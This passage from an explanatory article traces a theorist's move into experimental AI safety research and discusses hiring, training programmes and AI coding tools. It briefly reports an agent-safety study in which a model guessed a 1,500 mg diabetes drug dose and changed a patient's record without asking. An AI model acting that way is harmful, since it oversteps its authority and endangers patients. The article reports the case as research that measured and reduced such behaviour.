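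To find out why, they trained two more programs directly on the test levels to decide when to call the mentor. One was given the game's image and asked for help 11.4 per cent of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other was given only the first agent's internal representation of the game, and asked 6.1 per cent of the time with the coin present and 13.4 per cent without it. The first agent had apparently never learned to represent the coin, since in training it could win just by going right.

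This is a problem for the theorems, which rely on the agent recognizing an unfamiliar situation. Plaut could hardly have discovered it by proof, because it depends on what a particular training method happened to teach the agent.

By March 2026 he was training language models and publishing alone. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) uses 144 tasks in which a model works with simulated tools. In one, a user asks for a larger dose of a patient's diabetes drug but doesn't give the amount. One model guessed 1,500 mg and changed the patient's record. After safety training, the same model asked the user for the dose.

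Plaut ran 27 models on every task, producing 3,888 records of behaviour. Two of the models also scored every record for safety and helpfulness. He then trained four fairly small open models to prefer the records with better scores. Earlier research on chat models suggested that training for helpfulness would remove the safety their developers had built in, and he expected the same result. But the models behaved unsafely on these tasks from the start, so there was little safety to remove and he had to change the experiment. He trained them first for safety and then for helpfulness, and they kept 84 per cent of the safety gain. For example, if training only for helpfulness gave a safety score of 1.5 and training only for safety gave 2.5, a model trained for safety and then for helpfulness would score 2.34.

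Much of the skill lay in ruling out misleading results. Plaut kept half the tasks for testing and repeated the work with three different random splits. Whichever model scored the training records, the other scored the results, so that a trained model couldn't do well just by learning one scorer's quirks. He still could not rule out that his helpfulness training was ineffective. Theorists rarely have this problem, because a correct proof leaves no other explanation to rule out.

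Plaut also needed a great deal of computing power. The design had 480 combinations of model, settings and random split. At about 20 hours each on a graphics processor (GPU), the chip usually used to train models, that comes to 9,600 hours, or 400 days on a single GPU. At $2 an hour, renting one for that long would cost about $19,000. Plaut describes the lack of computing power as a significant obstacle. It limited him to small models and to training methods that adjust only a small number of added parameters.

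His first experimental paper came five months after he arrived at Berkeley, one that involved training agents came after 13 months, and a solo paper on training language models came after two and a half years. He kept proving theorems throughout, so his move to experimental work was part-time.

The order of names on Plaut's papers is different now. His doctoral field lists authors alphabetically, so Goel always came before Plaut. In machine learning, readers assume that the first author did most of the work and the last one supervised. On his website, Plaut marks the lead and senior authors of each paper, a sensible precaution for anyone with alphabetical papers who applies to a machine learning employer.

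### How people learned

Few employers want to teach these skills. BlueDot's *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, based on conversations with more than ten organizations, reports that the organizations most need people who can "hit the ground running". MATS Research attributes this to a shortage of senior researchers, each of whom can supervise only a few juniors properly. Most newcomers therefore have to learn these skills before they apply.

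Plaut learned at least partly through joint projects. In 2021, well before working with Plaut, Nguyen co-wrote a paper on teaching agents when to ask for help. The two have since written at least four papers together. A theorist who joins such a project can contribute a precise question and learn the experimental side from an experienced collaborator. This fits the advice Lauffer gave the Cooperative AI Foundation, which was to look for mentors, collaborators and concrete projects. He didn't discuss how to learn engineering, perhaps because he had been writing experimental papers since early in his doctorate.

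Work in industry is slower but pays a salary. The charity 80,000 Hours suggests in *AI safety technical research* that, for many people, the best way to test whether they suit the work is to take an ordinary job as a machine learning engineer. The leaders in its 2025 survey also recommended startups for engineering experience. Plaut spent two years at Lyft, although he didn't go there to prepare for safety research.

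MATS takes about three months. The Cooperative AI Foundation's grant for two scholars there came to roughly $17,000 each. MATS says a fellow in Oesterheld's stream can expect one or two hours of individual meetings a week. That is 12 to 24 hours over twelve weeks, so most of the learning has to come from doing the project. Some employers told MATS Research that three months is often too short to tell whether someone can work independently.

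A course alone is rarely enough. Several leaders told 80,000 Hours that a short course or fellowship can teach a talented applicant enough about AI to be hired for roles other than technical research. Employers in the MATS interviews still saw a need for intensive training in machine learning and for practice navigating large codebases written by other people. University courses seldom provide that practice.

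80,000 Hours repeats an old rule of thumb that DeepMind's safety team was probably willing to interview an engineer who could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. At 20 hours a week, 300 hours takes 15 weeks, or about one semester. 80,000 Hours has also seen exceptionally talented people move into safety from other quantitative fields in less than a year. Alek Westover, who recently graduated from MIT, may be one of them. He worked on data structures and online algorithms and is now on Redwood's technical staff.

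### Have AI coding tools lowered the barrier?

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. If this self-reported figure is even roughly right, a game theorist might reasonably wonder whether to spend a semester learning to write such code.

In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, Tristan Hume describes how a hiring test changed. He works at Anthropic on making programs run faster, and he designed the take-home test for engineers who want to join his team. Over 1,000 people have taken it. By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have done better to hand the whole task to Claude. A later model, Claude Opus 4.5, matched the best human result within the two-hour limit.

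Hume didn't want to ban AI, since engineers use it at work. He replaced the test with puzzles in a tiny, strange programming language, for which Claude had little relevant experience. Candidates may still use AI tools, and they are tested partly on how well they judge when to build a tool of their own. He found that his team's remaining work was mostly hard debugging, designing systems and checking that they are correct. This concerns performance engineers rather than safety researchers, and models have improved since, but the reasoning applies to any employer. If Claude can pass a test alone, the employer learns nothing about an applicant who passes it and will look for something harder.

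MATS Research likewise concluded that automation may raise the level of skill required. Its interviewees found that senior engineers got much more out of coding tools because they noticed badly designed code. Junior engineers often accepted it uncritically, and someone had to rewrite it later. A theorist who has just learned to program would be in the junior group.

In the same interviews, organizations expected to need fewer junior people to run experiments within two to five years, and more people with the judgement to choose good problems. Most technical organizations also expected people who invent new lines of research to become more valuable within two years. This is better news for theorists, who practise choosing problems for years as doctoral students, though their sense of which auction problems matter may not extend to neural networks. These are predictions, and MATS had not formally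 checked how well its 2024 report held up.

The adverts have hardly changed. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026), dated 30 June, lists the same desired experience as the January version, and the interviews are still in Python. However, the advert still directs readers to the safety report on Claude 4, a model from 2025, so the company may not have revised the text. Google DeepMind's June advert for a research scientist may show a change. It requires at least two years in "engineering and agentic assistance", an ambiguous phrase that may mean experience of working with AI agents. Redwood's mentors still want people who can run experiments quickly, and a good coding tool can presumably make a beginner faster.

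Coding tools have probably made it much easier to learn to run an experiment, but only a little easier to get hired to run one. A coding model today could write most of the programs for the CoinRun project, and might even suggest the comparison with an agent that asks for help at random. Without that comparison, a researcher with working code would have seen all five methods beat the agent that got no help, and drawn the wrong conclusion. Theorists are trained to look for the case that breaks a claim, which should help them notice when such a comparison is missing. But a graduate still needs an employer, a university or a grant to get 400 days of GPU time.
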